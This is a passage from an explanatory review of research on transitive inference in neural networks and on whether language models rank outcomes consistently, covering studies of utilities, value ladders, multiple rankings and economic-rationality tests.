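Transitive inference means extending an order to pairs an agent was not trained on. In a typical experiment, the agent earns rewards for picking A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The experimenter then tests whether it picks B over D.

An agent that has memorised the right answer for all ten pairs among five items has transitive preferences but has inferred nothing. Seven items form six neighbouring pairs and 15 others. A network that has learned the six neighbouring pairs could answer the other 15 in 2^15, or 32,768, ways without changing its reward in training. Only one of these sets of answers contains no cycles. If networks regularly end up with that set, their architecture or the training algorithm must favour it.

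Pairs that include A or E are weak tests of whether an agent has worked out the order. A is always rewarded and E never is, so an agent can answer correctly by remembering only that. B and D each beat one neighbour and lose to the other, which is why *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* calls BD the crucial pair. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that the psychologists Bryant and Trabasso used five items instead of three with young children so that they could avoid testing the end items.

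### Getting the right answer without logic

An agent can choose B over D without reasoning that B beats C and C beats D. Suppose it keeps a score for each item, and training tries to make the winner of each pair score 1 more than the loser. In each round, the algorithm checks how far each trained pair falls short of that gap, raises the winner by half the shortfall and lowers the loser by the same amount. The scores develop like this:

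| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After round 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Eventually | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

In round 1, B gains 0.5 for beating C and drops 0.5 for losing to A. By round 2, A is ahead of B, so B drops only 0.25 for losing to A but still gains 0.5 for beating C. D changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so B is now ahead of D even though no step has compared them.

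The adjustments have to depend on the shortfall. If every win added 0.5 and every loss subtracted 0.5, B and D would stay at 0 however long training lasted. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* (Ciranka, Linde-Domingo and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from simulations with eight items. A simple learning rule separated only the two end items from the rest, while a rule that took account of the existing difference between two items' values put all eight in order.

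Scores also make distant pairs easier. If the agent chooses according to the sigmoid formula used for reward models, the final scores give it a 73% chance of being right on neighbours, 88% on items two places apart and 95% on items three places apart. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect and find it in people and animals. Step-by-step reasoning would make distant pairs harder, because an agent that remembers each link 90% of the time remembers all three links between A and D only 73% of the time. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) derives both patterns from simple assumptions about noise.

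In three experiments, Ciranka and colleagues gave 128 people feedback only on neighbouring pairs. The participants chose correctly on about 70% of the other pairs and did better on pairs further apart in the order. The model of their choices fit worse when it included step-by-step chaining.

In associative explanations of transitive inference in animals, rewards similarly give each item a value, and the animal picks the item with the higher value. Chee (2011), in an undergraduate thesis, *Cognitive Mechanisms for Transitivity in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, tested this on ten monkeys by giving two food pellets for some correct choices and one for others, sometimes with the larger rewards at the bottom of the order. Reward size significantly influenced the monkeys' choices.

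Other results are harder to explain this way. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) describes monkeys that were rewarded many times for choosing F over G before they were taught the whole list from A to G. The extra rewards for F didn't disrupt the rest of the order. Separate scores can explain this, because in the calculation above a pair stops affecting the scores once its gap reaches 1. But over many sessions the monkeys also learned to expect new items to beat F. A new item would start with a score of 0, below F, so the monkeys had also learned something about the structure of the task.

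### Recurrent networks that subtract

The agent in the calculation has a score for each item by design. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* (Kay, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) studied recurrent networks of 100 units with no built-in scores. Each of the seven items was a random list of 100 numbers. The network received one item, then nothing for a short delay, then another item, and had to indicate which ranked higher. Training covered the six neighbouring pairs in both orders, or 12 questions, and the test added the 30 questions from the remaining pairs.

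Kay and colleagues trained 200 networks under each of ten conditions. They varied which connections training could change, how strong the connections between units were at the start, and how heavily training penalised strong connections and high activity. All 2,000 networks answered the 12 training questions correctly. The last two columns give the number out of 200 that also got all 30 new questions right:

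| Initial strength | Penalty | All connections trained | Only recurrent connections trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 200 | 181 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 198 | 165 |
| 2 | 0 | 192 | 110 |
| 4 | 0 | 162 | 65 |

A network that guessed would get all 30 right about once in a billion attempts, so even the 65 successes in the bottom corner weren't luck. The other 135 networks in that group did equally well in training but didn't extend the order fully.

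Among simpler models that saw both items at once, all 100 logistic regressions and all 100 feedforward networks succeeded. The logistic regressions' success nearly follows from their design, because they can only add a score for the left item to a score for the right one. The design of feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, allows them to treat each pair separately.

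The recurrent networks learned to subtract when they started with small weights and all their connections were trained. When the first item arrives, the network's activity moves to a point on a line where the items lie in rank order. For example, A might be at 3, B at 2, D at 0 and G at −3. During the delay before the second item, the activity rotates half a turn, which moves B from 2 to −2. The second item then adds its own position. B followed by D gives −2 + 0 = −2, and D followed by B gives 0 + 2 = 2, so a negative total means that the first item ranks higher. When Kay and colleagues simulated this rotation without the rest of the network, it still separated the two answers.

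They also added enough noise to the successful networks to cause mistakes. All of these networks showed the symbolic distance effect, although none had been trained to show it.

To compare the networks with people, Kay and colleagues gave the task to 392 people online, using seven images and a one-second delay. By the end of training, 292 of them did better than chance on the training pairs. These 292 were right 60% of the time when they first saw untrained pairs without end items. The 65 people who scored above 80% on the training pairs were right 75% of the time. People tended to respond faster when an end item came first than when it came second. The subtracting networks did the reverse, so people probably don't solve the task that way. Networks with the strongest penalties and only their recurrent connections trained showed the same pattern as people and succeeded 200 times out of 200,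 so subtraction along a ready-made line is only one of the reliable solutions.

### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

A language model can get an order from its training or from its prompt. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these two sources in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer had two layers with eight attention heads per layer. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions in the input. The items to be ordered were seven images of handwritten characters.

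In one version, the order stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. The network trained only on neighbouring pairs but did better than chance on untrained pairs at every distance, and best on the most distant ones. The result held across ten runs.

In another version, each prompt had a new order. The prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with the correct answers, then asked about one of them. The network learned to answer these questions, but it did no better than chance on untrained pairs without end items. It had learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy the answer, and its accuracy depended on the attention heads that did the matching. Adding the feedforward layers of a standard transformer made no difference.

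This kind of failure creates preference cycles. The network has to pick one item from each pair, so if it correctly picks B over C and C over D but guesses between B and D, it will pick D over B about half the time and complete a cycle.

Two changes to the training fixed the problem. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs among the training questions, the network learned to infer the order from the prompt, though without a symbolic distance effect. It also succeeded after pre-training on linear regression, where it had to predict the output for a new input from examples in the prompt whose inputs and outputs were related by a hidden weighted sum. With no further training, it could then use a list of neighbouring pairs to work out the order of distant ones, and distant pairs were easier for it. The two tasks are related because a weighted sum over a pair of items is a score for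 the left item plus a score for the right one, so the pre-training had taught the network to fit separate scores to examples.

*An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* also used distant pairs in training. Its networks have connections that keep changing with experience. Each episode used new items, with 20 trials on neighbouring pairs followed by 10 on all pairs. After learning the lists A to D and E to H separately, the networks needed only the pair D and E to order items across both.

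Geerts and colleagues also tested full-sized language models on stated orders of 20 items, without letting them reason in writing. The models did better when the order agreed with real-world knowledge, such as a whale being larger than a goldfish. Telling them to imagine the items on a number line worked better than telling them to imagine a circle, except in the smallest model, Gemma 1B. Some of that difference may be because imagining a circle is confusing when the question is about size.

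### Items along a line

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained even smaller transformers, with one layer, two attention heads and, by Singh's count, about 50,000 parameters. The lists had 10, 15 or 20 items. For the 15-item list, Singh trained the network on 28 comparisons (14 neighbouring pairs, each in both orders) and tested it on the other 182.

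A transformer represents each item as a vector, and training can move these vectors anywhere. In the 15-item network, they ended up close to a single line. Their positions along the direction in which they varied most had a correlation of 0.96 with their true ranks. By then the network made almost no mistakes on the new pairs, but the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers was still larger for items further apart in the order. The symbolic distance effect was therefore still present in the network's confidence.

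Singh attributes the line to weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights throughout training. Suppose each answer depends on the difference between two items' scores, and neighbours must differ by at least 1. For three items, the scores −1, 0 and 1 do this with the smallest sum of squares. Any part of an item's vector that doesn't affect its score adds to the total without improving an answer, so the solution with the smallest total puts every item on one line. In runs without weight decay, the items never formed a line.

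The argument predicts equal spacing, but the trained networks bunched the middle items and stretched the ends. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, but the proof accounts for that and still gives equal gaps. The training objective is a more likely cause, because it rewards wider gaps without setting a minimum. Narrowing a middle gap reduces the weights more than narrowing an end gap does, because it moves many items closer to zero instead of just one.

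The networks learned the training pairs almost immediately and extended the order to new pairs later, but then lost some of that ability as training continued. Singh reports results from when accuracy on the new pairs peaked, so they show the networks at their best. A developer with only the neighbouring pairs could not have found that point, because accuracy on those pairs was already near its maximum. Singh also didn't test whether moving an item along the line changes the network's choices.

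### Why the same training can succeed or fail

Geerts and colleagues' transformer could infer an order from a prompt, but its training data determined whether it learned to do so. When copying answers was enough, it learned to copy. In Kay and colleagues' experiment, the kind of training data stayed the same, but the success rate ranged from 33% to 100% depending on the initial weights, the penalties and which connections could learn.

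Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, explain such differences by how much a network represents items separately and how much it represents particular pairs. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) works out the extremes. A model that only adds up contributions from separate items has to rank them, so it extends the order to pairs it wasn't trained on. If a model instead has a separate representation for every pair, it can memorise the training answers, but they give it no information about an untrained pair such as B and D.

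An order is easy to extend to new pairs because a network only needs a separate score for each item. Such scores aren't enough for equivalence, in which two items belong together if each belongs with a third. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) found that models with fixed internal features failed to extend equivalence to new pairs, while networks that could change their features during training succeeded.

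Representing pairs is useful when most comparisons in the training data follow an order but a few contradict it. The model with separate scores cannot learn these exceptions. It gives equal scores to the items involved in the contradiction, as the Bradley-Terry model does with the three raters, and ranks the rest correctly. A network that learns every exception needs some representation of particular pairs, and the more it relies on that, the less it can infer from its training about pairs it hasn't seen.

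## Do language models rank outcomes consistently, and does consistency grow with scale?

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

The small networks in the last two sections learned an order that their designers had put into the rewards or the training pairs. Nobody trains a language model on a ranking of kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid impacts. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have one anyway. They put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They then asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of them. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, along with Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights. (The paper's appendix lists 28 open models.)

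Mazeika and colleagues measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores made more decisive choices and had fewer preference cycles. In the largest models, the chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. A Thurstonian model also predicted choices on held-out pairs more accurately for more capable language models. The researchers conclude that language models develop value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these systems become more coherent with scale.

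The paper treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences and makes no decisive choices. A forced choice also hides preferential gaps, so this measure can't show that larger models have fewer of them.

The cycle rate is better evidence. An agent that chose at random would cycle on 25% of triads, so the largest models clearly follow some order. But many of the outcomes differ greatly in value, and a model can avoid most cycles just by getting the easy comparisons right. In the section on measurement, the agent choosing among 100 holidays cycled on only 0.03% of triads, even though it picked at random between similar holidays.

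Larger models could also have fewer cycles without any change in their ranking, just because they choose the higher-ranked option more often. The noisy agent in the section on measurement had a single ranking, but it picked the better of two neighbouring options only 60% of the time and cycled on 22% of triads. A larger model with the same ranking that picked the better neighbour 90% of the time would cycle on only 2%.

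### Lotteries and steps towards a goal

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models value a lottery at its expected utility. They included lotteries among the options, fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of the prizes. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1 for $100 and −1 for $0. A lottery with a 50% chance of each has an expected utility of 0, so if its fitted utility is 0.3, the error is 0.3.

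The average error was smaller in more capable models. The fitting procedure doesn't guarantee this result, because it treats a lottery as another option and sets the lottery's utility from how often the model picks it.

The same trend appeared when the question stated no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be an average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by how likely each is. Across models, the error on these implicit lotteries had a correlation of −0.68 with MMLU score.

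Another test looked at whether models value some states as a means to others. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and slacking off does 20% of the time. If promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion 0, hard work should have a utility of 0.7 and slacking off 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, the fit was much worse.

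The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These questions were hypothetical, so the answers don't show what the models would do in a real task.

### Probes and a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues looked for the utilities inside the models by recording a model's internal activity while it read one outcome at a time. They fitted linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from this activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to the choices did.

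Because the models read each outcome alone, the probes can't have picked up a comparison between two options in the same prompt. But the researchers didn't steer the models along the directions they found, so the probes don't show that activity along those directions causes the choices. Later probing work tests directly whether it does.

They also tried to change a model's utilities through training. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play people with profiles drawn from US census data, each randomly assigned to one of the two main parties. Six simulated citizens voted on each question. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option with a probability matching that option's share of the votes. The training objective also penalised changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary text.

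After training, the small model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of the test questions, up from 73.2%. It named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of its answers to open questions, down from 36.6%.

The test questions were new pairs of mostly familiar outcomes. The researchers drew 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and trained the model on 80% of the questions, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. Like the networks trained on neighbouring pairs, the model had to extend the assembly's preferences to new pairs, but it had many more comparisons to learn from.

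The experiment shows that training can change which outcomes a model prefers, but the paper gives no cycle rate for the retrained model, so it's unclear whether the new preferences are more or less transitive than the old ones. The assembly's votes could themselves contain cycles, because a new group of citizens voted on each question.

### Do the answers reflect preferences?

One objection is that position bias affects the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret these answers as indifference, as with GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car, and average over both orders of the options. In support, they report that averaging improved predictions of new choices in a wide range of models.

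A fixed bias toward one answer could also produce that improvement, even if the models aren't deliberately expressing indifference. Suppose a model's logits always favour the answer "A" by the same amount. The bias will decide close choices and have little effect on the others, so the model will answer "A" in both orders only when the options are close in value. Averaging over the two orders would cancel the bias and improve the predictions, so it is a reasonable way to recover a ranking under either explanation.

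Other changes to the questions made little difference. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities stayed highly correlated with the original ones when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, reworded the instructions, replaced the labels A and B, or put the questions after long passages about software.

A more serious objection is that the questions are ambiguous. The prompt describes the options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. A model could take this as asking which piece of news is better rather than which outcome it would bring about. For example, news that a lifeguard has saved a child in a paddling pool might be worse than news that a lifeguard has saved a swimmer at a busy beach, because it suggests that something has gone wrong at the pool. Someone who prefers the news from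 the beach doesn't necessarily value the child's life less.

This matters most for the paper's best-known results, which are about how models trade off lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. The logarithm turns small differences in utility into large ratios. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a difference of 1.15 in b produces a ratio of ten to one, because 0.5 × ln(10) is about 1.15. A slight change in how the model interprets the question could therefore change the ratio a lot.

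Outcomes that involve the model itself raise a similar problem. A language model can't paddle a kayak, so its answer about kayaking might reflect what a person would want.

These doubts are about what the models value, not whether their answers are consistent. A model that treats every question as a choice between two pieces of news can still have transitive preferences about news.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have utilities more similar to one another's, and suggested that this is because the models trained on much of the same text. If so, the models may have inherited much of their ranking from the people who wrote that text.

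### Value ladders

If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to a new bicycle, they should also prefer a better holiday in Cardiff to the same bicycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether a model's preferences stay consistent as an outcome gradually improves. They took outcomes from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and turned each into a seven-step "value ladder". The original outcome is step 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above.

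In an example on the website for *Incoherent Values?*, at step 1 a person feels a faint flicker of contentment, at step 4 they are happy for ten minutes, and at step 7 they are happier than they have ever been.

The language model Opus 4.6 wrote the steps, and people revised 35 of the 146 ladders. Ajayi and colleagues then kept a ladder only if another model, GPT-5.5, chose the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the intended order. They also removed ladders with strong evidence that the steps changed more than the intended property. This left 100 ladders. The last check was lenient because it allowed inconclusive results. Of the original 146 ladders, only 9 clearly passed it and 115 were inconclusive.

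On average, the tested models chose the better step in 97.3% of direct comparisons. This figure is high partly because only the clearest ladders were kept, but it shows that the models could usually tell which step was better.

The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from other subjects. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and calculated how often the model chose the step. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative gives seven win rates, which should never fall as the steps get better. Each model produced 3,000 of these sequences, and on average only 59.5% had no decrease.

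For example, when the alternative was saving an alligator from death, GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose the human's happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

The table gives the percentage of sequences without a decrease for each model. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
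| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.0 | – |
| Mistral-Small | – | 59.8 |
| Ministral-3B | 58.2 | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – |

A decrease creates a preference cycle only when the rate falls from above 50% to below it. If a model chooses step 4 over the alligator 60% of the time and step 5 over the alligator only 40% of the time, it prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the alligator, and the alligator to step 5, which is a cycle. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the model prefers both steps to the alligator, so there is no cycle, although these choices usually violate strong stochastic transitivity, the stricter condition from the section on measurement. Cycles must therefore be rarer than decreases, which occur in 40.5%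 of sequences.

A model can also do well on this test by ignoring the steps. If it always chooses the alligator, all seven win rates are 0% and the sequence passes. This may explain part of Opus 4.6's high score, since its average win rates hardly changed from step 1 to step 7. With reasoning on, only 58% of its sequences had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest of any model.

Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the average was 68% for ladders about life and species and 38% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less consistent on subjects where the people who wrote their training text disagree. But there were only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so these differences may be due to the particular ladders rather than their subjects.

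### How many of the decreases are noise?

Even a perfectly consistent agent can fail this test by chance if its answers are random. Suppose two neighbouring steps both have a true win rate of 50%, and an experimenter asks about each 20 times. They will win equally often about 12.5% of the time, and the later step will win less often about 44% of the time, producing a false decrease. If all seven steps have a true win rate of 50%, the sequence will pass about 0.2% of the time.

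In less strict tests, Ajayi and colleagues found a significant upward trend in 77.2% of sequences. They also fitted a formula that predicts a model's choices from the step and the fixed alternative, and tested it on comparisons left out of the fit. In 95.1% of cases, the formula predicted these choices significantly better than versions fitted after shuffling the steps. These tests show that the models respond to the steps, but they don't show that the decreases are real, because a consistent agent with noisy answers would also show a clear upward trend with many small decreases.

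The researchers set the temperature to 0, which is the better defence because it makes a model choose its most likely answer nearly every time. They report that most win rates were close to 0% or 100%. If so, the calculation for a true win rate of 50% rarely applies, and random sampling probably explains far fewer of the decreases.

But a temperature of 0 can also exaggerate small changes. If a model at temperature 1 would choose step 4 over the alligator 52% of the time and step 5 only 48% of the time, then at temperature 0 it chooses step 4 every time and step 5 never. Repeating the question doesn't correct this, because the model gives nearly the same answer each time. The 20 answers are therefore closer to two independent observations, one for each order, so the trend test may overstate the trend's statistical significance.

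The paper's appendix describes a more direct check but gives no results. It simulates new answers from the observed win rates and calculates how often the simulated sequence has no decrease. If this happens less than half the time, the researchers would count the original decrease as genuine. But the observed win rates already include the decrease, so the simulations tend to reproduce it even if it arose by chance. Suppose two steps both have a true win rate of 50%, but win 11 and 9 times out of 20. Simulations from those results avoid a decrease only about 32% of the time, so the researchers would count this chance decrease as genuine.

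A more useful measure in the appendix counts a decrease only if the 95% confidence intervals for the two win rates don't overlap, as when one step wins 15 times out of 20 and the next wins 5. The paper doesn't report these counts either, so it's unclear how many of the decreases are large.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues accept that the inconsistencies are real, but argue that they could come from several rankings, each consistent. They asked seven open models to compare the populations of US cities, the half-lives of atoms, how funny jokes are, and which of two people a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

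Their model supposes that a language model picks one of several rankings at random each time it answers. It then either guesses or follows that ranking with some noise. If it uses ranking k, the probability that it chooses i over j is

P_k(i beats j) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × sigmoid(θ_ik − θ_jk)

Here α_k is the probability of guessing, and θ_ik is the score of option i in ranking k. The overall probability is the average over the rankings, weighted by how often the model uses each one.

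Three rankings can produce a cycle in the same way as the three raters in the Condorcet example. Two are enough if one is noisier than the other. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C 40% of the time and always follows it exactly. The other 60% of the time, it uses the ranking C, B, A, but follows it only 75% of the time for neighbours and 90% of the time for A and C. Then:

- A beats B 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of the time
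- B beats C 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of the time
- C beats A 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time

To estimate how many rankings each model uses, the researchers calculated an effective number that takes account of how often it uses them. Two rankings used equally often count as 2, but if the model uses one of them 90% of the time, they count as only 1.38. The method allowed up to five rankings and gave these results:

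| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97 |

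The exact numbers are uncertain. In simulations, the method worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five, and the fitting procedure had trouble in four of the 28 cases. But several rankings usually predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest improvements on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

Differences between a model's rankings don't always reflect differences in values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Since the population question has a correct answer, the model seems to have inconsistent information about Denver.

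Having several rankings can't explain all of the inconsistency either. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but those choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the researchers' noise model could explain. This may be because their test assumes equal noise for every option. The researchers also acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could look like several rankings.

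If a model's cyclic choices come from switching between consistent rankings, its win rates for A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices. A model that made each choice 90% of the time would total 270%, so switching couldn't explain its cycle, however many rankings it had.

These results are compatible with the low cycle rates Mazeika and colleagues found. With the wording and order of the questions fixed, the models usually fell short of strong stochastic transitivity by 1 to 9 percentage points more than noise would predict. Shortfalls of this size can be common even if cycles are rare.

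### Scale, post-training or reasoning?

Ajayi and colleagues dispute that consistency grows with scale. GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher on the ladders than the larger GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. The small models Ministral-3B and Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more consistent.

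Scale does seem to help when the models compare two steps directly. Without reasoning, accuracy rose from 95.8% for GPT-5.4-Nano to 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for GPT-5.4. Ministral-3B had the lowest accuracy of any model, at 90.8%. Larger models may therefore be better at telling which of two similar outcomes is better, but no better at comparing each of them consistently with a third. Mazeika and colleagues measured cycles across a much more varied set of outcomes, where small shifts in value rarely change a choice, so both groups' results could be right.

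There is some evidence that reasoning helps. Of the six models tested with and without reasoning, five had higher ladder scores with it, by 2 to 33 percentage points, while GLM-4.5-Hybrid scored about 9 points lower. But reasoning also reduced the share of sequences with a significant upward trend in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from models choosing the same option at every step.

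The evidence on post-training comes from a single comparison. GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1%, while the post-trained GLM-4.5-Hybrid scored 79.5% without reasoning. The website for *Incoherent Values?* presents this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and post-training selects among them.

But the researchers read the base model's probabilities directly, while they counted the other models' answers. If the win rates come straight from the probabilities, a fall from 71% to 70% is enough to fail the test, even though a model answering at temperature 0 would make the same choice both times. The paper's appendix also attributes the base model's low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but the results show a significant upward trend in 87.4% of its sequences. These descriptions conflict, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

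Mazeika and colleagues can't separate scale from post-training either, because every model in their appendix is a chat model. The larger models may also have had more training data or better post-training. A clearer test would compare base and post-trained versions of the same models at several sizes, all scored the same way. It should also include newer models, since the most recent proprietary models given the ladder test were Opus 4.6 and the March 2026 versions of GPT-5.4.

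## Do language models trade off goods and risks as economic theory describes?

A ranking of outcomes shows which one a model prefers, but not how much of one good it would give up to get more of another. Economists study these trade-offs by varying the amounts and prices of a few goods, and researchers have given language models the same kinds of tests.

### Dividing a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 100 points to spend on two goods. The goods were meat and tomatoes in one version, money today and money in a month in another, money for the model and money for a stranger in a third, and two assets, only one of which would pay out, in the fourth. The researchers ran each version 100 times, and in each run the model made 25 choices at different prices. They scored each set of 25 choices with the CCEI, which reaches 1 when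 a single utility function can explain them all. They also ran the same experiment with people.

| | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The original test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply when the researchers restated prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", even though the same bundles were available. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from 11 listed bundles instead of dividing the points itself. Both changes affected people less.

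Chen and colleagues also fitted utility functions to the original choices. For all four pairs of goods, GPT-3.5's function was close to √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. An agent maximises this function by dividing its points between the goods in proportion to how many units of each a point buys. For example, if a point buys 3 units of meat or 1 of tomatoes, the agent spends 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. So GPT-3.5 may have applied one rule to the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were. The people in the experiment treated the goods differently, and gave their own money nearly three times the weight of the stranger's.

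But this rule can't explain the lower scores. If GPT-3.5 had applied it to the numbers in the reworded prices, it would have bought equal amounts of both goods, which never violates GARP.

High scores on this test are also weak evidence of transitivity. When there are just two goods, any loop of revealed preferences contains two purchases that contradict each other. The test therefore can't detect an agent whose purchases are consistent in pairs but form a cycle of three. Andrews points out that language models can answer far more questions than people, so researchers could use more goods and budgets.

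### Assigned roles and moral choices

Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 to act as an elderly person or someone with a college education, for example, did not change its scores. However, Wen (2025) later found more GARP violations and a lower CCEI when models acted as specialists such as biotechnology experts or economists.

Seror replaced the goods with moral opinions. The 39 models read five statements, including one that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. They had to choose one of 100 sets of answers, with each answer on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The sets worked like a budget, so a model could move one answer closer to its own view only by moving another further away.

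Seven models beat chance at the 5% level, and two of them also did so at the 1% level. But one of the seven had a CCEI of only 0.333. Seror cautions that the design lowers the scores, because each list was a random sample of the permitted answers and could leave out the set that a consistent model would pick.

Seror also estimated the answers that each of the seven models would ideally give. These fell between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. Random choices would probably produce similar estimates, so these may not reflect moderate views. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, answered 0 to every question when it could choose freely, but the ideal answers estimated from its later choices were between 2.2 and 2.8.

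### Logits as noisy utilities

Buchanan and Foster measured preferences from logits as well as from finished choices. They rely on a model of human choice that Daniel McFadden published in 1972. In this model, each option has a fixed utility plus some random noise, and a person picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

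P(A) = sigmoid((u_A − u_B)/τ)

Here u_A and u_B are the fixed utilities, and τ is the size of the noise. A language model uses the same formula to choose between two letters, with logits in place of the fixed utilities and temperature in place of τ.

Economists have to estimate people's fixed utilities from many choices, while they can read an open language model's logits after asking a question once. But the formula holds even for an untrained network, so researchers still have to compare logits across questions to find out whether the preference is stable.

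### Six tests on 170 portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models which of two investment portfolios they preferred. Each question gave the portfolios' expected returns and their standard deviations, which measure how far the actual return tends to be from the expected one. The 170 portfolios combined returns from 2% to 18%, in steps of 1, with standard deviations from 10% to 55%, in steps of 5. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven were open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The other five were proprietary, so the researchers mostly estimated the probability of each answer by repeating the questions.

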